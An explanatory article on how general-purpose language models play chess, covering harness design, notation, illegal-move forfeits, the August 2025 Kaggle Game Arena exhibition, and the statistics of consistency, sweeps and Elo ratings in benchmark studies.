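# What general-purpose language models playing games reveal about consistency over long horizons

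## How a language model plays a game, and what consistency means

A large language model is a program that continues a text, a fragment at a time, following patterns in the very large body of writing its developer trained it on. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These models are called general-purpose because their developers build them for many tasks, from programming to answering medical questions, rather than to play one game. Researchers and companies have nevertheless had them play quite a few games. In August 2025 Google and its data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public site where models from competing developers play each other. The site started with chess, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. Other experimenters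 have used Go, the negotiation game Diplomacy, Pokémon and a simulated shop.

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* gives the usual case for using games as tests: games have a winner, stronger opponents make them harder, and observers can read the reasoning that a model writes out. Games also require sustained performance. A model answers an exam question once, but a chess game requires about forty sound moves in a row, and one bad move can lose the game even if the other thirty-nine are good. Games therefore provide evidence, which exam scores do not, about whether a model that performs well at one moment will also perform well at the next moment and the next day.

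### One turn of chess

A language model only exchanges text, so it needs a second program, called the harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model the game, collects and checks its moves, and determines how much of the past appears in the next prompt. Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, the published code behind the Kaggle contests, is a typical harness. A component called OpenSpiel holds the true state of the game. On each turn, the harness sends the model a prompt containing at least the current position and the name of the player to move. The model replies in free text and, as instructed, finishes with a line such as "Final Answer: d6". The harness extracts the move and checks that it is legal, OpenSpiel applies it, and the harness prompts the other player with the new position. This repeats until the game ends.

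The position usually travels as a line of FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), which describes a single moment of a chess game. Here is one from the final of the August 2025 Game Arena exhibition, between OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, after White's second move:

`rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Small letters stand for black pieces, capitals for white ones, and digits for the number of empty squares in a run. So `pp1ppppp` is Black's row of pawns with a gap in it, and `2p5` shows the missing pawn two rows further on. The rest of the line means that Black is to move, both sides may still castle on either wing, no *en passant* capture (a special pawn capture) is available, one ply (one player's turn) has passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the game is in its second full move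 (a pair of plies).

PGN (Portable Game Notation) records the same game as a list of moves. The Spectator's *LLM chess* printed the first 22 moves of this one, and at this point the list reads `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3`. Each entry gives the piece and the square it lands on, with no letter for a pawn. Grok 4, playing Black, answered with the pawn move d6. The list grew to `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6`, and the FEN became:

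`rnbqkbnr/pp2pppp/3p4/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 3`

The choice of notation changes the test. FEN gives the model the current position. With only a list of moves, the model has to reconstruct the position by following every move from the start. This tests state tracking, which means keeping a correct account of a situation as moves change it. But FEN leaves out how the position arose, so a player who sees nothing else cannot tell whether the game is heading for a draw by repetition.

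Suppose Grok 4 had answered Bd6 instead. The harness would have rejected the move because Black's own pawn on e7 blocks that bishop. The penalty for an illegal move depends on the rules of the event. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that players in the exhibition had no list of legal moves and no outside tools, and that a model had three retries after an illegal move before it lost the game, a loss called an illegal-move forfeit. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real case from its own harness, in which a model tried to capture diagonally with a pawn on d5, but the target square, e4, was empty.

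Such details can change results considerably, so a game score measures a model together with its harness. In the default set-up of Kolasani and colleagues, the model has to request the board and the list of legal moves through separate commands before it plays. When they put both into the prompt and left only the command for making a move, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini (at its low reasoning setting) against an opponent playing random moves rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, counting a draw as half a win. The gain is equivalent to seven more wins in thirty games. *Game Arena* offers a majority-voting mode, in which the harness samples several answers and plays the most common one. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the checking code itself. In the most extreme version, the code also picks the moves, without calling the model during play.

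### Strength, steadiness and repeatability

A single result reflects at least three properties at once. Average strength is how well the model does over many games, which testers express as a score or a rating computed from scores. Within-run consistency is how evenly it plays throughout a game. Run-to-run variance is how much its results differ when it replays the same game.

A player can be consistent from one game to the next but not within each game, or the reverse. Suppose two players each make two blunders (moves that sharply lower the chance of winning, as a chess engine judges it) in forty moves. One blunders at random points, while the other plays thirty clean moves and then blunders twice in the last ten. Their blunder rates are identical, but the second player has a problem with endings or with length. If it fades this way in every game, its run-to-run variance is tiny but its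 within-run consistency is poor. A model that plays evenly within each game, but at club level in one and beginner level in the next, has good within-run consistency but high run-to-run variance.

For someone relying on a player, repeatable results often matter more than the average. Suppose two players each win 80% of their attempts across ten chess positions, all of which are winning with correct play. The first player wins the same eight positions every time and always fails in the other two. The second has an 80% chance of winning each position on each attempt. Someone working with the first player can quickly find the two bad positions and give them to somebody else, but the second player could fail in any of the ten. The second player's chance of winning a given position five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the first player is certain to do so in eight of the ten positions.

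Researchers who test AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software, with limited supervision) have measured this difference. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks. Steady scores 1 and Erratic 0.36. A player that always loses also scores 1, so the score means little without the average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable running alone. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses the chance of *k* successes in a row, *p*ᵏ, and treats the gap between *p* and *p*ᵏ as ability that appears in a one-off score but that the agent cannot sustain.

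Real systems can look a lot like Erratic. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times through the same set of tests. The overall score hardly changed between runs, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and passed the other 16 in only some runs.

The same program can give different answers to the same prompt, partly by design. Models usually choose each fragment of text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the models allowed it, and attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds ambiguous instructions and changes of strategy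 between attempts as possible causes.

In games, the opponent's play varies too. Kolasani and colleagues played two settings of their chess engine, Dragon 1, against each other a thousand times, and measures such as game length had standard deviations of 10 to 40% of their average. Some of the spread in a model's results against that engine therefore comes from the engine. Broken connections and timeouts can also look like inconsistency. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* discards runs that failed for such reasons. Kolasani and colleagues discarded them in games against the random player but counted them in games against the engine, reasoning that a user would experience these failures too.

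### Two kinds of long horizon

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps, or the length of time, over which someone has to keep it on course. A forty-move chess game has a fairly long horizon. A long horizon can involve either of two quite different situations, and the harness determines which one a model is in.

In running-context play, the harness adds each new turn to the earlier ones in the text the model reads, called its context. The model has to use this growing text as its memory of what has happened, what the plan was, and which facts are out of date. The model's mistakes also stay in the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the very simple task of keeping a running total of numbers from a list in the prompt, then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the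 models did at the hundredth turn. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect.

Conversation experiments suggest that a running context hurts a model's consistency across attempts more than its best performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them to 15 models one at a time. Average performance dropped from 90% to 65%. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task widened considerably. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that 17 models did worse when the answer options of medical questions were spread over several turns. Both experiments hold back information that the model needs, so they are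 not quite like a chess game in which the harness supplies the full position every turn.

In fresh-prompt play, each turn is a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. Kolasani and colleagues use this design for chess. They reason that a chess engine needs only the board, and they had also noticed in early trials that a long move history made some models worse at following instructions. Only the position carries over, so a lost rook stays lost, but an idea from move 15 is gone by move 16 unless the model arrives at it again from the board. Planning ahead still helps, because each move affects later positions.

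If a model deteriorates late in a fresh-prompt game, the cause must lie in the positions, which may be harder or less like anything in the training text. In running-context play, the cause could also be an overloaded memory. Many harnesses fall in between, adding the list of past moves to an otherwise fresh prompt. When Kolasani and colleagues tried this, one model's score rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and another's from 73.3% to 76.7%. With thirty games per setting, those gains amount to four games and one game, too few to settle whether the history helps.

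### The arithmetic of long games

Small error rates add up quickly over a long game. Suppose each move a model makes is legal with probability *q*, independently of the other moves. The chance that two moves are both legal is *q* × *q*, and the chance that all *n* moves in a game are legal is *q*ⁿ.

| Chance that one move is legal | 40 moves | 100 moves | 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 67% | 37% | 0.004% |
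| 0.999 | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |

A model that chooses a legal move 99 times in 100 would still attempt an illegal one in about one in three forty-move games. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find the length at which the chance of a clean run falls to some level *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*q*). For an even chance, that gives 69 moves at *q* = 0.99 and 693 at *q* = 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times longer, so a small improvement on each move can determine whether a model finishes its games.

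The independence assumption strongly affects the result, especially when a model is allowed retries. Suppose a model's first attempt is illegal one time in ten. With three retries, and if every attempt were independent, all four would fail on one move in 10,000, and the model would get through 99.6% of forty-move games without a forfeit. But a model that has misread where a bishop stands may well misread it again on the retry. If every retry repeated the first mistake, the figure would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and where they fall can only be found by counting. The formula also holds *q* fixed, whereas a real hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) can rise or fall during a run, and players sometimes recover from their errors.

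### What "untrained" means

Most of the models in these contests are untrained at the game only in the sense that their developers did not deliberately train them to play it. Google describes them as not built to specialise in any game, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), a Chess.com article, calls them general-purpose tools that nobody programmed specifically for chess. But a model trained on internet text has very probably absorbed many of the opening manuals, annotated games and PGN files found there. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they usually infer that a model is "untrained" from what its developer says about its purpose.

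Chess engines work differently from language models. Stockfish, the strongest of the well-known engines, searches through the legal moves in a position, the legal replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It skips branches that cannot affect its choice. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that a small neural network, trained on evaluations of millions of positions, scores the positions that the search reaches. The engine processes several million positions per second, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the documentation for a standard test of computer speed. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead reached superhuman play through millions of games against itself. Google wrote in August 2025 that engines of this sort would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

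The difference in design between Stockfish and a language model matters more for consistency than the difference in strength. Stockfish's code generates the legal moves and chooses among them, so unless it has a bug, it cannot attempt an illegal move at any point in the game. A language model without tools has nothing that enforces the rules. It produces a move the same way it produces any other text, and whether the move is legal depends on how well the model has kept track of the board.

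## The August 2025 chess tournament between general-purpose models

Game Arena opened with a three-day chess exhibition on 5–7 August 2025. Eight models took part: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reproduces the announcement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who warned that models play games "not very well atm!"

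The exhibition was a knockout tournament with four-game matches, as Wind (2025) describes in *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament* on Chess.com. Kaggle seeded the bracket from its own preliminary tests, so high-ranked models met low-ranked ones in the first round. A match tied at 2–2 went to a single deciding game, called an Armageddon game, in which a draw was enough for Black to advance.

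A fourth illegal attempt at the same move lost the game. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025) gives a limit of 60 minutes per move, while Wind mentions no per-move clock. On either account, time pressure does not explain the mistakes.

Kaggle had the models play many games off stream and streamed replays of a small random selection at an adjusted speed.

### The quarterfinals

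All four quarterfinals ended 4–0. Kimi K2 lost fastest, to o3. Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that none of their four games lasted more than eight moves, and that each ended when Kimi K2 failed four times in a row to give a legal move. Kimi K2 played good moves as long as a game followed known opening theory. After that, its written reasoning in some games had the pieces on the right squares but misstated how they move, and in others, including the second game, it had pieces on the wrong squares.

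DeepSeek R1 lost all four games of its match against o4-mini, two of them by checkmate. Pinhata writes that both models looked like strong players in the first few moves of each game. The quality of play then dropped sharply, with invented facts about the board and repeated blunders.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were level until move nine of their first game. Claude, with Black, then pushed a pawn to g5, which lost a pawn and broke up the shelter around its own king. Gemini, which won the match 4–0, was 32 points ahead in the fourth game, on the usual scale where a pawn counts as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and a full starting army is worth 39. With two queens on the board, it still left pieces where Claude could take them for nothing. It won anyway because a player that far ahead can survive almost any mistake, so a one-sided score against a weak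 opponent can hide a lot of unsteady play.

Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in Pinhata's view, played the best chess of the day. It seemed to target undefended pieces. Pinhata wrote that the other models struggled to picture the whole board, understand how pieces interact, and make legal moves, but that Grok 4 had so far shown none of these weaknesses. Pinhata based this on four games against an opponent that kept giving pieces away.

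Illegal moves decided many of the quarterfinal games. According to Pinhata, only the match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude had more checkmates than forfeits. If every game ended in checkmate or forfeit, at least eight of the sixteen were forfeits. *AutoHarness* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the losing quarterfinalists, owed 78% of its losses in the Game Arena chess competition to illegal moves.

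In the same paper, Flash wrote programs to check its moves, and the harness prompted it again with a warning whenever a program rejected one. Chess was among the harder games, taking 64 rounds of revision, but the finished programs let no illegal move through in tests on 145 text games. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with these programs won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%. These results combine different games, so they do not show that Flash would have beaten Grok 4 at chess. They do suggest that part of the gap between models in the exhibition came from keeping to the rules rather than from strategy, and that a different harness might have produced a different bracket.

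### Why four attempts did not save Kimi K2

Retries help only if a model's errors are independent, and Kimi K2's record suggests that its errors were not. It forfeited four times in at most 32 moves, or at least once every eight moves. For four independent attempts in a row to fail that often, each would need about a 0.59 chance of being illegal (*e*⁴ = 1/8). At that error rate, the model would have about a 3% chance of playing its first four moves without a retry, which is hard to reconcile with Pinhata's account of untroubled openings.

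Clustered errors fit much better. Suppose a model always plays legally in seven positions out of eight, but misreads the eighth so badly that 95% of its attempts there are illegal. About 12% of its first attempts are then illegal overall. If attempts failed independently at that rate, all four would fail, and the model would forfeit, about once in 5,000 moves. But because the failures all occur in the same positions, the model forfeits in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of those positions, or about one move in ten overall.

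Wind notes that viewers could read how the models responded to their failed attempts, so the models evidently had some sign that a move had failed. But a player can know that a move is illegal without knowing whether the mistake lies in the piece, the square or the rule. Majority voting has the same limit, because extra samples can correct a random slip but not a misreading that most of them share. New information, such as a list of legal moves, would have helped Kimi K2 more than a fifth attempt.

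### The semifinals and the final

| Round | Result |
|---|---|
| Quarterfinals | o3 4–0 Kimi K2 |
| | o4-mini 4–0 DeepSeek R1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro 4–0 Claude Opus 4 |
| | Grok 4 4–0 Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Semifinals | o3 4–0 o4-mini |
| | Grok 4 3–2 Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5–0.5 o4-mini |
| Final | o3 4–0 Grok 4 |

On the second day, o3 swept o4-mini, a smaller model from the same family, winning one game by checkmate in 12 moves. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* reports that Grok 4 won the other semifinal 3–2 against Gemini after an Armageddon game. Sportsermon's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament Semifinals Recap* gives more detail, but it calls the models "chess engines" and is not a very reliable source. In its account, Grok 4 fell behind early because of blunders, stayed in the match partly through its knowledge of openings,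 and won the tie-break when Gemini lost its queen in the endgame.

Grok gave a different account of the tie-break. When Chessdom questioned it after the semifinal, Grok replied that the regular games had finished 2.5–2.5 and that it had advanced by drawing the Armageddon game as Black. This reply deserves little trust, because there were four regular games, which cannot produce five points.

Grok 4 then lost all four games of the final to o3. It dropped a bishop early in the first game and briefly recovered in the third, according to Sportsermon's *The Rise of OpenAI's o3 in Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament*. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that Grok 4 lost its queen repeatedly. The games lasted 35, 30, 28 and 54 moves, according to MoneyOval's *How did o3 blank Grok 4-0 in AI chess?*, which gives move accuracy, a score for the quality of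 a player's moves, as 90.8% for o3 and 80.2% for Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o4-mini for third place with three wins and a draw, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

The game printed in The Spectator's *LLM chess*, whose opening moves earlier illustrated FEN and PGN, is probably the fourth of the final, since it ended at move 54. Both models followed a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for ten moves. Then o3, playing White, advanced its e-pawn, and Grok 4 replied with a bishop move that attacked the white queen along the long diagonal, with a rook behind the queen. o3 needed to move its queen but developed a bishop instead (`12. Bg2`), and lost the queen in exchange for a bishop.

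Four moves later Grok 4 gave the advantage back. A white pawn had just captured on d6, attacking both the black king and queen. Grok 4 took the pawn with its queen (`16... Qxd6`), which allowed a white knight to fork king and queen from f5. Capturing with the king would have avoided the fork. By move 22, after further exchanges, each side had one rook left, and o3 had six pawns to Grok 4's five. Each player had lost a queen through a blunder, and o3 went on to win.

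The stronger finalist, o3, also went from book moves to an elementary blunder within two turns. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* calls o3's play steady, which may be true compared with Grok 4's, but this game shows that o3 was still inconsistent.

### What a 4–0 score shows

If two players are exactly equal and never draw, a four-game match has sixteen equally likely outcomes, and in two of them the same player wins every game. One match in eight therefore ends 4–0. A tournament of eight matches between equal players would contain one sweep on average, so a single sweep is weak evidence that the winner is the stronger player.

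The exhibition had six sweeps. The four in the quarterfinals are already strong evidence that the models were not equally good, since the chance of four sweeps in four matches between equals is (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096, and lower still if games can be drawn. Kaggle had also assumed that the models differed when it drew up the bracket.

The first-round favourites were probably much stronger than their opponents, at least under these rules, where a model that cannot keep track of the board loses through its own errors. If each favourite had a probability *p* of 0.8 of winning each game, the chance of all four matches being sweeps would be only about 3%. For that chance to reach 50%, *p* would have to be about 0.96.

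This calculation assumes that the games in a match were independent, but they may not have been. The Spectator notes that almost all the games began with the Sicilian. If a model tends to reach similar positions and misread them in similar ways, four games provide less information than four independent trials, just as Kimi K2's four attempts amounted to fewer than four real chances. In a fairly extreme case, each match would have only two independent results, one for each colour, and the other two games would repeat them. The chance of a sweep between equally strong models would then be one in two, and the chance of four sweeps one in sixteen, which would be only suggestive evidence of real differences. The case for real differences is still good, but the longer series of games behind the leaderboard is stronger evidence for it than the bracket.

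### Whether Grok 4 collapsed

The BBC quotes Pinhata's remark that, until the semifinals, nothing looked likely to stop Grok 4. Viewers then saw the favourite play badly and lose. A stronger opponent and ordinary luck are enough to explain the defeat.

Grok 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash 4–0, tied Gemini 2.5 Pro 2–2 before the Armageddon game, and lost 0–4 to o3. A player of constant strength would get these results against a weak, a middling and a strong opponent, and opponents in a seeded knockout tend to get stronger each round. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won all twelve of its games.

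Going by Game Arena's ratings, o3 had close to an even chance of beating Grok 4 by 4–0, the result that looked like a collapse. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the difference *d* between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting as half. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, a gap of 291 points, so o3's expected score is 0.84. If there were no draws, o3 would sweep a four-game match with probability 0.84⁴, or about 50%. If one game in ten were drawn, o3 would win 79% of games outright and sweep 39% of matches.

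These ratings are estimates on a human scale, so the gap between them may be somewhat too wide or too narrow. They may also include the streamed games, but four games among forty or more would not change them much. Even if Grok 4 had been as strong as o3, it would have lost 0–4 one time in sixteen.

The stream showed recorded games, and nothing in the published format indicates that the games shown on the last day were played last. An apparent slump over the three days may therefore reflect only the broadcast schedule, not the tiredness or loss of confidence that can affect a human player between Tuesday and Thursday.

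Grok 4 seemed to blunder more in the final than in the quarterfinal, but the difference may be due to its opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept losing its own pieces and posed few threats, while o3 attacked Grok 4's pieces and so gave it more chances to blunder. Showing that Grok 4 itself had become less reliable would require comparing its error rate in positions of similar difficulty, or having it play the same opponent again. The games do show inconsistent play within a single game, such as ten sound opening moves followed by the loss of a queen to a two-move tactic.

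### The leaderboard since the exhibition

Kaggle bases its leaderboard on an all-play-all system, in which every model plays every other many times, and never meant the knockout to settle the ranking. Google announced over a hundred matches for each pair, but when the first ratings appeared, Chessdom quoted the organisers as saying "40+ matches per pairing". Even at the lower figure, the 28 pairings among the eight exhibition models come to at least 1,120 games, if a match means one game, compared with 33 in the whole exhibition.

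Suppose o3's true rate of winning against Grok 4 is 84%. Its observed rate will typically be off by about 18 percentage points over four games, 6 points over 40 games, and 4 points over 100. A round-robin also prevents one bad tie-break from eliminating a model, as happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a rating is still an average, so it doesn't show how much results vary from run to run.

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest Elo rating and Gemini 3 Flash the second highest, according to Kelly, who scheduled a streamed match between them for 4 February. Six months earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished third in the exhibition and Gemini 2.5 Flash had lost every game. Kelly describes the newer models as a significant improvement on the 2.5 generation.

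Google owns Kaggle, helped build the arena and has models in first and second place, so readers may want independent confirmation of the results. Outsiders can use the published harness code to check the conditions. A lead in an Elo table shows that a model scores better than the others in the pool, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model plays in absolute terms.

Illegal moves decided many games in August 2025, but the strongest newer models make far fewer of them. A separate ranking, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, with 99.8% legal moves at its medium reasoning setting. Even if every retry repeated the first mistake, a model with that record would forfeit within eight moves in fewer than 2% of its games, compared with all four of Kimi K2's games in the tournament.

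## Chess strength and illegal moves measured over many games

The exhibition's four-game matches were too short to measure how strong each model was or how often it broke the rules. Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models in longer series, usually of 30 games or more. Their first opponent was a program that picks legal moves at random, and in early trials many models did badly even against that.

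### Thirty games against a random player

The model always plays Black. Each turn, it receives a fresh prompt and can choose from three actions. `get_current_board` returns the board in Unicode chess symbols, `get_legal_moves` returns the legal moves, and `make_move` plays a move and ends the turn. Each turn allows up to ten exchanges between the model and the harness, and three attempts at a valid reply. A model that runs out of either loses. A game that reaches 100 full moves is a draw.

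Kolasani and colleagues call such losses instruction-following failures. The category includes forfeits for illegal moves, but a model can also lose by sending replies that contain no action the harness can recognize, or by repeatedly requesting the board. Unusable replies were more common than illegal moves, at about 123 versus 75 per 1,000 moves. Some models chose an illegal move right after receiving the list of legal ones.

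The main results compare reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with models that answer directly:

| Average result against the random player | 15 reasoning models | 29 non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost by instruction-following failure | 24.4% | 71.9% |

The random player almost never checkmated a model, so the models caused nearly all of their own losses. The averages overstate the models' performance because they exclude another 35 models that lost every game by failing to follow instructions.

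A model's ability to follow the rules of chess doesn't always match its ability to win. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games, nearly always by reaching the move limit. It kept to the rules for a hundred moves at a time but could not checkmate an opponent that moved at random. DeepSeek R1 won 23% of its games but lost 60% through instruction-following failures. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games in an average of about 20 full moves.

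Kolasani and colleagues also tried repairing R1's replies by passing them, along with some from GPT-4.1 Mini, to a model of the GPT-4.1 family that wrote the final reply. No game then ended in an instruction-following failure, and R1's score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. The same method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 won only one of its own 80 games against the random player, and GPT-4.1 Mini won none of 84, so the winning moves must have come mainly from the reasoning models, which had been finding good moves but failing to give them in a usable form.

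### Counting blunders

To judge individual moves, Kolasani and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the position before and after each one. A formula from the chess site Lichess turns the evaluation *c*, in hundredths of a pawn, into a percentage chance of winning, which simplifies to

100 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*c*)).

A move that lowers this chance by 30 points or more counts as a blunder. From a level position, that means losing the equivalent of about 3.8 pawns, or slightly more than a knight. GPT-4.1 Mini blundered on 31.3% of its plies. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort.

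These rates depend on the positions as well as the player. A player who is 2.3 pawns behind has a winning chance below 30%, so no further mistake can count as a blunder. A weak player who spends most of the game in lost positions may look steadier than it is. A random opponent also creates few deliberate threats, so a model that blunders on 4% of its plies here might well blunder more often against a good player.

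### Turning results into a rating

The more promising models went on to play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to a rating of about 250 on the site Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. As before, the Elo expected score, here for a player rated *R* against an opponent rated *R*ᵢ, is

*E*ᵢ(*R*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵢ − *R*)/400)).

Kolasani and colleagues treat the engine's ratings as fixed and compute the maximum-likelihood estimate of the model's rating *R*, which is the value that makes its actual results most probable. At this rating, the expected scores add up to the actual total, so Σ(*S*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ(*R*)) = 0, where *S*ᵢ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. They then add 35 points because the models always played Black, which is at a slight disadvantage.

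At low reasoning effort, o3 came out at 758, the highest rating in the study. The average Chess.com player has about 611. Putting the published results back into the formula gives 723 before the correction for Black, and also shows how well a single rating describes o3's play:

| Dragon level (rating) | o3's actual score | Expected score at the fitted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (250) | 81.8% | 94% |
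| 2 (375) | 72.7% | 88% |
| 3 (500) | 75.8% | 78% |
| 4 (625) | 68.2% | 64% |
| 5 (750) | 71.9% | 46% |
| 10 (1375) | 3.0% | 2% |

The fit is poor because o3 scored almost as well against level 5 as against level 1, although the engine's nominal rating is 500 points higher there. Its results against level 1 alone would give it a rating of about 546, and those against level 5 alone about 948.

One possible reason is that o3 loses a certain share of its games through its own mistakes, whoever the opponent is, which would be a failure of consistency. Another is that Dragon's lowest levels are closer in strength than their labelled ratings. The results of xAI's Grok 3 Mini favour the second reason. Its score fell from 51.5% against level 1 to 25.0% against level 5, which corresponds to a difference of about 200 points between the two levels rather than the labelled 500.

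### How wide the error bars are

The same mathematics gives the margin of error. Each game adds *E*(1 − *E*)(ln 10/400)² to the Fisher information, and the standard error of the rating is one over the square root of the total. For 30 games against an equal opponent, *E* is 0.5 and the total is 30 × 0.25 × 0.005756², or about 0.00025. The standard error is then 63 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or ±124 points.

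A model that scores 50% in thirty games against an opponent rated 1000 could therefore easily have a true rating of 880 or 1120. Halving the margin takes four times as many games, and a margin of ±25 takes about 740 games. Lopsided matches give less precise ratings. With an expected score of 90%, the margin after thirty games is ±207, and if the model wins every game, the formula gives no finite rating.

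o3's 197 games against Dragon leave a margin of about ±65. This covers only the luck of the games. It does not include any error in the engine's labels, which for o3 may matter more.

Unfinished games can also shift a rating. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini failed to answer within ten minutes in 14 of its 63 games against the two lowest levels. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted such games as losses, but their published totals by level leave them out. Against level 1, o4-mini scored 61.1% in the 27 games it completed. Counting its six timeouts at that level as losses lowers the score to 50%, a difference of nearly 80 rating points.

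### Changing the format

Kolasani and colleagues varied the prompt and repeated the thirty games against the random player with o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low reasoning effort. In the set-up where the only available action is making a move, the prompt already includes the board and the legal moves.

The table compares some of the changes with the margin that chance alone would exceed in about one in twenty comparisons between two sets of thirty games. The margin depends on how many games were drawn, so the lower figure assumes as many draws as the scores allow and the higher figure assumes none.

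| Model and change | Score | Difference | 95% noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, only the move action | 73.3% → 96.7% | +23.4 | 10–17 |
| o4-mini, board as FEN instead of Unicode | 73.3% → 95.0% | +21.7 | 10–18 |
| o4-mini, board as plain letters | 73.3% → 88.3% | +15.0 | 12–20 |
| o4-mini, FEN, legal-move list removed | 95.0% → 86.7% | −8.3 | 10–14 |
| Grok 3 Mini, only the move action | 61.7% → 71.7% | +10.0 | 12–24 |
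| Grok 3 Mini, board as FEN | 61.7% → 63.3% | +1.6 | 11–24 |
| Grok 3 Mini, FEN, legal-move list removed | 63.3% → 36.7% | −26.6 | 11–24 |

Three differences are larger than noise even on the cautious assumption: o4-mini's gains from FEN and from having only the move action, and Grok 3 Mini's decline without the legal-move list. The gain from plain letters is uncertain, and the other differences could easily be due to chance.

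Without the legal-move list, both Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini did worse than in the FEN runs that had it, though o4-mini's drop is within the noise. The runs without a list used a FEN board because the default set-up's Unicode diagram does not show castling rights or possible *en passant* captures. Comparing them with the default set-up therefore mixes the effect of removing the list with the effect of changing the board format. On that comparison, Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini rose from 73.3% to 86.7%.

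Showing o4-mini the list of past moves raised its score by only the equivalent of one game in thirty, but its blunder rate fell from 11.2% to 1.6%. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. Thirty games contain many hundreds of moves, so falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The move history probably helped both models play better moves, though this was not clear from their scores alone.

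### ChessArena and the effect of a legal-move list

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) had 13 models play over 800 games, mostly against each other. The usual prompt contained the position in FEN and the last ten moves, and a model could retry five times after a failed move. Most entrants also received the list of legal moves, because they could not play effectively without it. Even so, 31.1% of games ended because a model could not produce a legal move, while 25.2% ended in checkmate. Several models were rated below a player that moved at random.

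None of the models won a game against Maia-1100, an engine trained to play like a human amateur and rated about 1600 on Lichess. Each model played Maia at most eight times, which limits how much this result shows about their strength. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would win none of eight games about 6% of the time.

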